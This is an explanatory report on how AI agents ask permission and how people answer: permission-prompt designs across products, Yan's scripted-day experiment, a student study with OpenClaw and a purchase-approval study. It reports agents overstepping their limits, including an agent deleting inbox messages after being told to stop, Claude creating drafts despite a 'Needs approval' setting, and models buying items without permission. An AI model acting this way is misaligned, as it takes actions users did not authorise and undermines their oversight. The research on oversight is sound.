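# Which AI agent actions human reviewers refuse, and why

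## How an agent's action reaches a reviewer

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal that a person has given it. Besides describing flights to Lisbon, as a chatbot can, an agent can buy a ticket, put the trip in a calendar and email the arrival time to a colleague. Programmers use agents to write software, offices use them for correspondence and record-keeping, and in September 2026 Meta and OpenAI both launched agents for personal errands. Because an agent's mistakes can send unwanted emails or spend someone's money, many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person to allow or refuse them. This request is called a permission prompt, and the person who answers it, usually the agent's user, is the reviewer.

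Reviewers' answers are the most direct evidence of which actions people will leave to a machine. But those answers depend on software that most users never see, which approves or blocks many actions before a reviewer is asked.

### Tool calls and the pause before them

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation in other software and supplies the details, such as "send email" with a recipient and a body. The program around the model reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets services list their operations and agents call them by name. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that this arrangement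 leaves a natural place for a checkpoint. A separate program between the agent and the service can read each call, then forward it, block it or hold it, without running the operation, until a person answers.

A checkpoint is of little use unless it sits outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no mechanism enforced it. Google's Chrome browser uses both external checks and instructions to the model. According to 9to5Google, software checks a fixed list before the browser's agent opens a banking or medical site, but the agent itself "will try to pause" for the user before a payment or a message.

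### The answers a reviewer can give

Most prompts let the reviewer allow the action once, allow it in future, or refuse it. The scope of the lasting permission differs by product. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Always allow" on an approval card covers later actions through one connected account, and a narrower option covers only those classed as low-risk. In Work, an office agent from the French company Mistral, "Always allow" covers a single function, such as saving a comment, for the rest of the session, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an agent that operates the user's browser. Its lasting permission covers a whole website, although the agent still asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorization.

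Refusing an action permanently is harder than approving it permanently. None of the three companies lists a permanent refusal among the answers on the prompt. Someone who never wants an agent to send invitations has to look in the settings, where Anthropic, for instance, lets users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A person who is happy with an action can approve it permanently with one answer, while a person who objects has to refuse each time the agent tries it. Refusals therefore accumulate relative to approvals in any log of answers, even if nobody's opinion changes.

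When a task brings several prompts, the reviewer can also give partial approval, allowing some actions and refusing others. Work then skips the declined step or asks how to proceed. Some products also let people amend a proposal. The classic side panel of Claude in Chrome shows a plan with the websites the agent will visit and the approach it will take. Its "Make changes" button rejects the plan so that the user can describe a better one. A log would record that click as a refusal, even though the user wants the task done.

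The reviewer can also let the agent start and then interrupt it. Mistral offers a stop button but warns that once an action has reached the outside system, users should treat it as done. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user can press "Stop" or take over the task and finish it by hand. But if the browsing is part of a longer job for Gemini Spark, another Google agent, Spark may continue in a remote browser or with a different tool until the user cancels the job itself.

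### Refusing an action and insisting on being asked

People withhold permission in two ways that studies often conflate. They can refuse an action, meaning the agent must not do it, or they can make it ask-first, meaning they want to decide each time. Yan gives the example of paying for an airport ride that the user has requested. The task requires the payment, but the user may still want to be asked before the agent pays. When a survey respondent answers no to "would you let an agent spend money without checking with you?", we learn about their ask-first preferences but very little about how often they would refuse an actual purchase.

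The distinction matters more because most people choose "ask" when they write a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance about a whole kind of action. A count of such rules would make people look very restrictive, even though they might later approve most of the actions they are asked about.

Approval of one action does not give an agent lasting permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a formal model of agents that offer help unprompted. The model keeps a running estimate of what the user wants, which every acceptance or rejection updates, and a separate ledger of what the user has authorized, which only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a revocation can alter. An agent whose user has approved forty emails may reasonably predict approval of the next one, but under this model it still has no authority to send that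 email.

### Who decides which actions need an answer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems for user-level permissions, which are rules that can differ from one user to the next. Most of the systems are research proposals from 2024 to 2026. The paper splits each system into three layers: how the user states a preference, how the software turns it into an internal rule, and how the software enforces that rule while the agent runs.

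The user can lose control at any of the three layers. Five of the 21 systems give users no way to state a rule and instead predict one from the user's request or the surrounding context. Six accept rules in everyday language, and most of those use an AI model to translate them. Five offer a fixed menu, like a phone's "always, once, never" options. At the enforcement layer, only three systems let the user make the decision as it arises. IsolateGPT and GAAP treat the answer as a new rule and apply it to later requests, while Prudentia asks again on every request. The other 18 might prompt a person, but only after the software flags a violation.

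Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex (OpenAI's desktop agent). Four relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. Agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, whereas chat mode needed permission to open it.

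The researchers found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting for that action was "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the call carried a tag marking approval as not required. When questioned, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times across June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft is a minor action, and "write an email to my landlord" could arguably be read as permission to do it. But a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would have assumed that Claude asked before every such action, and so would a researcher counting that user's refusals.

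These observations come from outside closed products, which change quickly. OpenAI now describes settings for connected apps that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", depending on the account and the app.

### What consumer agents ask about

The newest consumer agents all treat emails, purchases and deletions as sensitive to some degree, but they handle them differently.

Meta (2026) states that its personal agent Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can only suggest an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want a prompt for every small step, because people who get too many prompts start approving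 them by reflex.

OpenAI's equivalent is a set of always-on agents called dots, and users define what they may do on their own (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Payments follow a stricter rule. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), in which the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For now, it has kept the approval step while extending the feature to US subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

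| Agent | Sending a message | Buying | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Asks first | Asks first | Not among the named examples |
| ChatGPT with connected apps (OpenAI) | Asks, runs or denies, depending on settings and risk | Same; through Wallet, approval and a security check each time | Asks, runs or denies, depending on settings and risk |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Depends on the mode the user picks | Barred | Permanent deletion barred |
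| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Aims to ask first | May hand the final payment step to the user | Aims to ask before modifying data |
| Work (Mistral) | Asks first unless pre-authorized | Not among the named examples | Asks first unless pre-authorized |

The purchase column shows why these products' refusal records would be hard to compare. A Claude in Chrome user never refuses a purchase, because the agent isn't allowed to propose one. A Gemini user may get a request for permission or may have to complete the payment by hand, which is neither an approval nor a refusal. Google also warns that its agent might mistakenly complete a purchase without permission. Muse and Wallet users do get a question about buying, and users of ChatGPT's connected apps may get one too, depending on their settings. A vendor can also change how its agent handles an action by rewording its rules. Another version of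 Anthropic's Claude in Chrome guide lists permanent deletion among the actions that need the user's explicit permission, so reviewers under that version would see deletion prompts that the stricter version rules out.

### Refusal, detection and wrongful refusal

The refusal rate is the share of all prompts reaching reviewers that they refuse. The detection rate is the share of dangerous or unwanted actions shown to them that they refuse. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of required actions (those the task needs) shown to them that they refuse.

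In an invented case, a woman asks her agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, put the trip in her calendar and tell a colleague when she lands. The agent proposes ten actions and asks her about each. Eight are required: read the calendar, search for flights, search for hotels, open her stored passport details, buy the flight, reserve the hotel, add the trip to the calendar and email the colleague. The other two, reserving paid parking at the airport and deleting last year's booking emails, are overreach because they go beyond what she asked. She allows the parking but refuses the passport access, the deletion and the email to her colleague, which she would rather write herself.

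Her refusal rate is 3 of 10, or 30 percent. She refused one of the two overreach actions, a detection rate of 50 percent, and two of the eight required ones, a wrongful refusal rate of 25 percent. "Wrongful" here means only that the task required the action. She may have had good reasons to withhold her passport number, so Yan scores what a task authorizes separately from what the person prefers.

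With the same judgement, she would have a different refusal rate if the product asked her about different actions. If the agent reads the calendar, runs both searches and adds the calendar entry without asking, six prompts remain and she refuses three, a refusal rate of 50 percent. If the agent asks only about spending, she approves the flight, the hotel and the parking, and her refusal rate is zero, but the agent deletes the old emails without asking her.

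The refusal rate depends on the share of prompts that concern overreach (p), the detection rate (D) and the wrongful refusal rate (W). If every prompt concerns either a required action or overreach, the refusal rate is pD + (1 − p)W. In the first version of the trip, that gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30. Reviewers control D and W, while the vendor's rules largely determine p. Letting harmless actions run without asking raises p and usually the refusal rate too. Blocking the worst actions outright, as Anthropic does with purchases in Chrome and OpenAI does with some requests in ChatGPT, removes prompts that people might well have refused and can lower the refusal rate.

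Yan's experiment shows the size of the effect with real people. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, of which 11 were required and 7 were overreach. One group of 34 answered a prompt for every action. Another group of 44 answered only ten prompts, seven of them about overreach, because a model had already approved eight required actions. Yan's figures work out to a refusal rate of about 27 percent for the first group and 41 percent for the second. The share of overreach refused was slightly lower in the second group, at 54 percent against 60, but a gap that small could be chance in groups of this size. If the second group had judged both kinds of action exactly as the first did, its refusal rate would still have been near 44 percent, because eight easy prompts had been removed.

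## Messages, posts and deletions in everyday tasks

When Yan's participants had to answer a prompt for every action, they refused about 60 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, but the rate varied widely by action. Nearly all of them let the agent phone an airport, while only a fifth let it announce their trip publicly.

### One scripted day, three ways of asking

Yan ran the experiment on August 4 and 5, 2026, with US residents from UserTesting, an online service that pays people to try out products. Yan excluded 8 of the 121 participants under criteria set in advance, leaving 113.

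Everyone watched the same assistant work through one scripted day. It handled email and the calendar in the morning, the user's trip to the airport in the afternoon, and the remaining travel plans in the evening. It described each action in plain words, including the recipient, amount or data involved. The screen did not label the seven overreach actions as overreach.

Most of the overreaching actions were of the same kind as actions the task required. The assistant needed to book a $35 ride to the airport, and it also proposed buying travel insurance and a lounge pass. It needed to delete a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary, and it also proposed permanently deleting an old work timesheet. It needed to message a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, and it also proposed the call to the airport and a public post about the trip. Only the two proposals to read private data (bank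 transactions and private messages) had no required counterpart.

The 34 participants in the first group answered a prompt for every action, and the 44 in the second answered prompts only for the ten actions that a language model had not cleared beforehand. The model cleared all three messages but left the ride, both routine deletions and all the overreach to the participant. The 35 in the third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions that fitted none of these categories, such as adding the trip to the calendar, ran without a prompt.

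### What people approved without having requested it

The table gives the share of permission prompts that people approved for each overreach action. The totals in the last column are smaller because only participants whose rule was "ask" saw a prompt.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Model screens first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
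| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
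| Post publicly about the trip | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

In the first group, five of the seven actions each got 11 or 12 approvals from 34 people. They included actions as different as buying a lounge pass, destroying a work record and reading someone's private messages. If people firmly ranked kinds of action, with deletion worse than spending, for example, we would expect more spread. But a group of 34 is too small to rule out modest differences. Two actions could tie even if their true approval rates differed by ten percentage points.

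The public post did worse than those five, but only by four or five people. It also came last in the other two groups, so the reluctance is probably real.

Yan doesn't explain why the airport call is an outlier, but the call costs nothing, discloses little and concerns the flight the user is about to catch. Some consumers also seem comfortable delegating this sort of errand. In a survey of consumers in several countries by the consultancy EY (2026), 34 percent said they would prefer an AI assistant to contact customer service and fix problems without their involvement. The much higher figure in the experiment makes sense because participants saw the call before it happened and only had to agree.

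The call also shows a weakness in the scoring, which counts each approval of it as a failure to detect overreach. But 30 of the 34 people approved it, and most of them presumably didn't mind it. Without the call, the first group approved 32 percent of the overreach, which raises its detection rate from 60 percent to 68 percent.

### The task counted for more than the kind of action

The same 34 people approved about 94 percent of the required actions, including the messages, the deletions and the payment for the ride. Some required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, were ones nobody would bother to refuse. These could raise the average, but not by much. The 94 percent corresponds to about 22 refusals, and even if all of them fell on the six required actions that spent money, sent something or deleted something, the approval rate for those six would still be 89 percent.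 For overreach of the same three kinds, the approval rate was 42 percent, or 31 percent excluding the airport call.

A person who allows a $35 payment that is part of the errand will often refuse a $12 payment a few minutes later if it is outside the errand. A list of "sensitive" kinds of action would predict these refusals badly. Of the roughly 164 refusals in the group, 142 concerned overreach.

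However, the required actions and their overreach counterparts also differed in other ways. The required deletions removed a promotional email and a spare copy, while the overreach deletion permanently removed an old record. The required messages went to particular people, while the unrequested post went to everyone. Yan built the day to compare permission designs, and these details may explain some of the difference between required actions and overreach. Software practitioners described a similar mix of reasons in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study. They cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it.

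### Rules that put the decision off

Standing rules can replace a stream of prompts, but the third group used them to settle very little in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

| Category | Allow | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| Sending or publishing | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Deleting | 5 | 29 | 1 |
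| Accessing private information | 2 | 23 | 10 |

Yan reports the "ask" counts and the full breakdown for private information. The other numbers can be calculated from the totals of actions the rules blocked or allowed.

During the day, the "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to the people who had written the rules, and those people approved 133 of them (67 percent). The group that answered a prompt for every action approved 40 percent. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. In total, 60 percent of the third group's overreach actions went ahead, and people had approved nine-tenths of those themselves. The third group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points) and 14.5 points less than the second. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan's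 correction for multiple comparisons.

Part of the jump from 40 to 67 percent arose because participants who had banned a category never saw prompts about it, which left the strictest people out of the 67 percent. Their absence cannot explain all of the jump. If we include the actions the rules blocked, and don't count the 15 that ran automatically as approvals, the third group still approved 133 of 245 overreach actions, or 54 percent. The number of prompts is not a good explanation either, since the second group answered about as many (10, against an average of 10.9 in the third group) and approved 46 percent.

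Yan's data do not show what else was going on. Perhaps people take a prompt triggered by their own rule as evidence that things are under control, and so examine it less critically, but this is a guess. The questionnaire does show that a sense of control was a poor guide to protection. Participants in all three groups reported a strong one, with no reliable difference among them, although the rule-writers let through 50% more overreach than the first group.

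The rules did not save much effort over so short a day. They reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing the rules took time. People who wrote rules spent 129 seconds in total on average, compared with 142 for people who answered every prompt, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Stating a preference and committing to it

Yan describes the result as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. A user who chooses "ask" expresses a preference about procedure and leaves the outcome open. Choosing "allow" or "never" means committing to an outcome in cases that have not yet come up, which few participants were willing to do.

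Participants' answers before the simulated day show this reluctance. Each participant judged two short examples per category, such as whether an assistant should delete an obvious duplicate on its own and whether it should permanently delete an old record to tidy up. In 22 cases, a member of the third group answered "do it automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, but only 11 of those pairs became the corresponding rule. When both answers were "ask me first", 51 of 52 pairs became "ask" rules.

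This caution was sensible given the rules available. Outside private information, participants wrote only six "never" rules, and by Yan's totals those six blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. A person who banned sending and publishing to stop the public post would also have blocked the reply to the dinner host, the message to the roommate and the invitation to the colleague, because one rule covered them all. Many more participants might have banned public posts alone, but Yan did not test narrower categories.

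Private information is harder to explain this way. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known that no legitimate need would come up, and people setting rules for real agents can't know that either.

People also approved some kinds of action they had earlier refused outright, once they saw a concrete case. Yan matched 56 of the overreach prompts in the third group to an earlier "never" from the same person about that kind of action. Participants approved 24 of the 56 (43 percent), and 17 of the 35 participants reversed themselves this way at least once. None of them broke a rule by doing so, because the rule they had written was "ask".

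People were still much less likely to approve an action if they had earlier answered "never". Where they had first said "ask me first" or "do it automatically", they approved 78 of 112 times, or 70 percent. But an earlier "never" was far from a reliable predictor of refusal. Differences between the two questions may explain some of the reversals. For instance, the earlier question described an unspecified add-on or pass, while the prompt named a $12 insurance policy for a trip already under way. People may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have been less careful the second time. The approvals alone aren't enough to tell which.

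No real money, messages or files were at stake, and a lounge pass is easier to approve when the participant isn't paying for it. Approval rates in particular could be quite different if people were using their own inboxes and bank accounts. The comparison between groups is more reliable because everyone worked through the same simulated day. Assignment to the groups was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rule group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. In the original random sample, the standing-rule group still blocked 25 points less overreach than the first group, so the later recruits did not create the effect. However, only 16 people in that sample were in the standing-rule group, and the interval runs from 10 to 40 points. The analyses of approvals and reversals were exploratory, and a session of about 11 minutes reveals little about what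 people do after months with the same agent.

### Students and an email to a professor

In a smaller study, *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five errands with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. The files were invented, and the email went out from a test account.

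After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how well it did, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers framed them | Success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
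| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The wish to be asked first was reliably stronger for the email than for any of the other four tasks, and trust was reliably lower for the email than for three of them. The task with the highest stakes, where a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment, scored much like the search for a deadline.

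This version of OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student. Asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped it, because the student might have wanted to add or remove context.

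That student wanted the agent to ask before sending the email and was not refusing the email itself. The rating of 4.65 is therefore weak evidence of how many of these emails the students would have turned down.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted without explicit permission, even though the user understands what it did and accepts that it did it competently. The term helps separate complaints about authority from complaints about mistakes. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder as well as answering.

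The evidence for regret is weaker than the name suggests. No rating scale measured it, so the researchers inferred it from written answers to a question about confusion and risk, which encourages people to look for objections. The students also gave the email their lowest rating for success, more than half a point below the next-lowest task, so some of the lost trust may simply reflect a less satisfactory email.

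Still, students generally preferred to keep some control even before that bad experience. In a screening survey of 64 students before the study, 6 percent wanted to delegate fully, while 42 percent were comfortable sharing control and 33 percent preferred to do most things themselves. After the sessions, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. None ruled out using the agent, though 9 would limit it to low-risk personal tasks.

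### Whether it was the irreversibility or the audience

The researchers take the pattern to suggest that users want to be asked when an action is both irreversible and visible to other people, rather than because of high stakes alone. The role of irreversibility is harder to establish. The researchers also classified the submission task as irreversible, but the agent only named a file, and the student could check the answer before using it. In effect, four of the tasks produced something for the student to read and use, and one resulted in an email to a professor.

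The email differed from the other tasks in several ways. No one could unsend it, another person would read it, the agent acted instead of advising, and the recipient's opinion mattered to the student. To separate irreversibility from visibility, the study would have needed tasks with only one of the two, such as permanently deleting a private file that no one else sees, or posting a comment on a shared document that its author can later remove. The set had neither kind of task, so any of the email's differences, alone or together, could have produced the scores. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies irreversibility and visibility independently while holding the stakes constant.

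Every student did the email second, so they had already watched the agent send something without asking when they rated the three later tasks. Familiarity or relief could also have influenced those scores.

Yan's list of actions happens to include some of the missing combinations. Deleting the timesheet was permanent but invisible to others, and 35 percent of the first group approved it. Anyone can see a public post, but its author can take it down later, and 21 percent approved it. The call to the airport reached an outsider and nobody could undo it, yet 88 percent approved it. Evidently, people don't refuse an action just because it is irreversible and reaches an outsider.

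The call and the email differ partly in what the other party might think of the user. A professor forms an impression of the student from an email, and a public post shapes what acquaintances think of its author, but an airport employee who confirms a departure time is unlikely to think about the caller. Neither experiment tested this. The measures also differ, since the students said how much they wanted to be asked, while Yan's participants said yes or no when asked. All 31 people who had set sending to "ask" then approved the call.

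### How many people would let an agent write unsupervised

In a YouGov poll of 1,126 adult US citizens in late June 2026, 28 percent said they definitely or probably would let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without human review. This tied with negotiating the price of a major purchase as the most accepted task on the poll's general list, which also included flying a plane and approving a loan.

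In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, most of whom viewed it favourably. Each person considered nine tasks from different areas of life and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. For communication, 25.3 percent of the answers were "the entire amount", the highest share of any area. The communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarizing conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Two or three of these never send anything to anyone, so the figure doesn't show that a quarter of people would consent to unreviewed email. Each participant saw only one of the five tasks, which leaves fewer than 60 answers per task.

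In this survey, Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement an open question about how the system should perform the task. Only 8.8 percent of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In Yan's experiment, by contrast, 81 percent of the standing rules were "ask". The samples and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and many people may take a final check for granted without mentioning it. But "ask" may have been popular partly because it was offered as a button, halfway between two answers that sound drastic.

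People may become more willing to let an agent write for them as they gain experience with it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that organizes a university seminar by emailing speakers, following up with those who do not answer and scheduling talks on the available dates. It shows the user each plan and draft. If a speaker asks for something its instructions do not cover, such as giving the talk by video, it stops and asks the user, then stores the answer as a rule for similar requests. Ten people used it over two days with simulated speakers, and three more deployments involved real seminars. Participants became more comfortable with handing work over, but still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context.

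The study had only ten participants, and it doesn't show what they would have done with an ordinary email agent. Still, the system suggests one way around the reluctance to commit. Yan's participants had to write a rule for all sending before seeing any messages, whereas in the seminar system the rule follows from a case the user has just decided and covers little more than that case. Yan proposes something similar. After a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could suggest an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

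The content of a message can matter as much as the act of sending it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *It's My Agent, Not Me* that people accepted fewer identifying details in a message when an AI agent, rather than a person, shared the information.

Users complain about the burden of reviewing an agent's actions. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. People writing about what the agent delivered usually said that something they valued, such as reliability or affordability, had been satisfied, but they usually said the opposite when writing about supervising it. This was true of supervision in all six groups of values that the researchers distinguished. People who post about an agent are unlikely to be typical users, but they have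 supervised one outside a laboratory.

Agents make many mistakes that reviewers could catch. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested assistants in a simulated world of businesses and correspondents. Some tasks gave the assistant a reason to contact someone the user had not approved. For instance, a user might write "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without having agreed that Dana should receive it. Three current models with only basic instructions avoided unapproved contact in 45, 65 and 68 percent of these runs. Fo, a commercial assistant sold by the researchers' own company, did so in 93 percent.

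Part of that came from Fo's safeguards rather than better judgement. With them on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails as with them off, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about. The safeguard held the message and Fo asked the user. This also led to unnecessary questions. In matched tasks where the user wanted the message sent, Fo asked 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the basic models.

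More importantly, the user in these tests was a program that had the correct answer and gave it every time. Yan's participants, who had to decide for themselves, approved between 40 and 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about. If Fo's customers answered as Yan's participants did, many of the emails Fo held back would be sent.

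## Purchases and payments

In Yan's experiment, about a third of the people who answered every prompt approved two purchases they had not asked for, $12 insurance and a $25 lounge pass. A shopping agent usually proposes something the user does want, such as a hoodie or a hotel room, and the user has to decide whether the agent may pay for that item without checking.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) studied this decision with 15 people, 270 imaginary purchases and 16 language models. It argues that an agent can find exactly the right item and still lack permission to buy it. All three authors work at ZOZO Research, part of a Japanese online fashion company.

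### Changing one fact at a time

Each purchase appeared on a card showing the shopper's history, the request, the product information, the return policy, the price against the shopper's limit, and the availability. The researchers took the shoppers' concerns from real reviews. For clothing, they looked for Amazon customers who had raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about at least two purchases. For hotels, they used Booking.com reviews that mentioned concerns such as noise and cleanliness. They wrote the prices, return terms and stock levels themselves.

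The 15 annotators treated the shopper's profile as their own. They chose the most they would let the agent do on its own: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". Their instructions warned equally against too much caution and too little.

For each shopper, the researchers started with a base card on which everything favoured the purchase. Eight of the shopper's other 17 cards had the same item and request but differed from the base card in one fact.

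| Fact | Base card | Changed card |
|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | Settles the shopper's known concern | Reviews disagree, or there is no information |
| Returnability | 30-day returns for about $8 shipping; free cancellation for hotels | Final sale, or non-refundable |
| Price against the shopper's limit | 60% of the limit | 12%, 35% or 90% of the limit |
| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |
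| Fit with taste | Strong match | Weak match |

If people are more cautious about one of two cards that differ by a single fact, that fact is the likely reason. The remaining nine cards combined several changes. One offered a very low price with no explanation, from a new seller without ratings. The 270 cases cover ten clothing shoppers and five hotel guests, with 18 cards each, and four or five annotators judged each case.

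### Most people wanted a check on a good purchase

The annotators did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of their 63 judgements of the base cards. They chose "confirm first" in 33 of these and "don't buy" in 4, so they might have approved the purchase in nearly all 37 cases if asked.

Most of Yan's rule-writers also chose "ask" for spending, but they did so before seeing any purchase and may reasonably have wanted details first. The ZOZO annotators knew the item, the price and the return terms, and still wanted a prompt in more than half of their judgements, so missing details cannot be the whole explanation. The study did not collect reasons, but people may like to know when money is about to leave their account, or the $8 return fee may have bothered them.

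Shimizu and colleagues report the full split of answers for three kinds of card:

| Card | Don't buy | Confirm first | Buy automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Weak match with the shopper's taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Very low price, no explanation, unrated seller | 39% | 37% | 24% |

The suspicious bargain drew the most refusals, but in about a quarter of judgements, reviewers would have let the agent buy it without asking. When the item was a final sale, nearly everyone chose "confirm first". Reviewers wanted a say in a purchase they couldn't return, but they rarely refused it.

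Annotators chose "buy automatically" more often for hotels (50 percent of judgements) than for fashion (25 percent). One possible reason is that cancelling a room was free, while returning a garment meant paying for shipping. But the hotel cards are based on only five guest profiles, and excluding two annotators who also co-wrote the paper narrows the gap to 41 versus 27 percent.

### How much the annotators disagreed

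Shimizu and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within each case to the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The version used here treats "don't buy" against "buy automatically" as a bigger disagreement than two neighbouring answers. Alpha was about 0.25, so two people judging the same card differed about three-quarters as much as they would have if the answers were shuffled among the cards. They gave the same answer 51 percent of the time, and all the annotators of a card agreed on only a fifth of the cards.

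Annotators agreed most about final sales, where pairs gave the same answer 71 percent of the time. Pairs matched 39 percent of the time on cards that varied only the price, and 34 percent on cards with a weak taste match, which is about the rate expected from choosing among the three answers at random. A default that seems sensible to one shopper would therefore annoy or alarm many others, especially if it depended on price.

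Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or indecision. No annotator judged the same card twice, so the study cannot show whether they would have given the same answers again. Shimizu and colleagues think much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, because an annotator's answers on some cards helped predict that person's answers on others.

The annotators were also playing a role, with someone else's budget, tastes and past disappointments, and no money changed hands. That might have made them more willing to let an agent buy than they would be with their own card, or more careful because they were trying to answer responsibly. Thirteen of the 15 were outsiders whom the researchers knew through work. The two authors supplied 30 percent of all the judgements, and one of them labelled all 270 cards. Both finished labelling before they saw any results, and the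 one who labelled fewer cards had not yet joined the project. Among the 13 outsiders alone, 25 of 45 base-card judgements (56 percent) withheld automatic purchase. With so few people, a different panel could easily have fallen below half. It is therefore safer to conclude that a large share of people want to be asked about a perfectly good purchase than that a majority do.

### Sixteen models with the same purchases

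The researchers gave the same purchases to 16 models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, but not the newest models. For each annotator, they looked at the cards on which that person had not allowed automatic purchase and counted how often a model bought anyway. Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in 39 percent of these cases, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.5 in 51 percent. Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest rate, at 87 percent.

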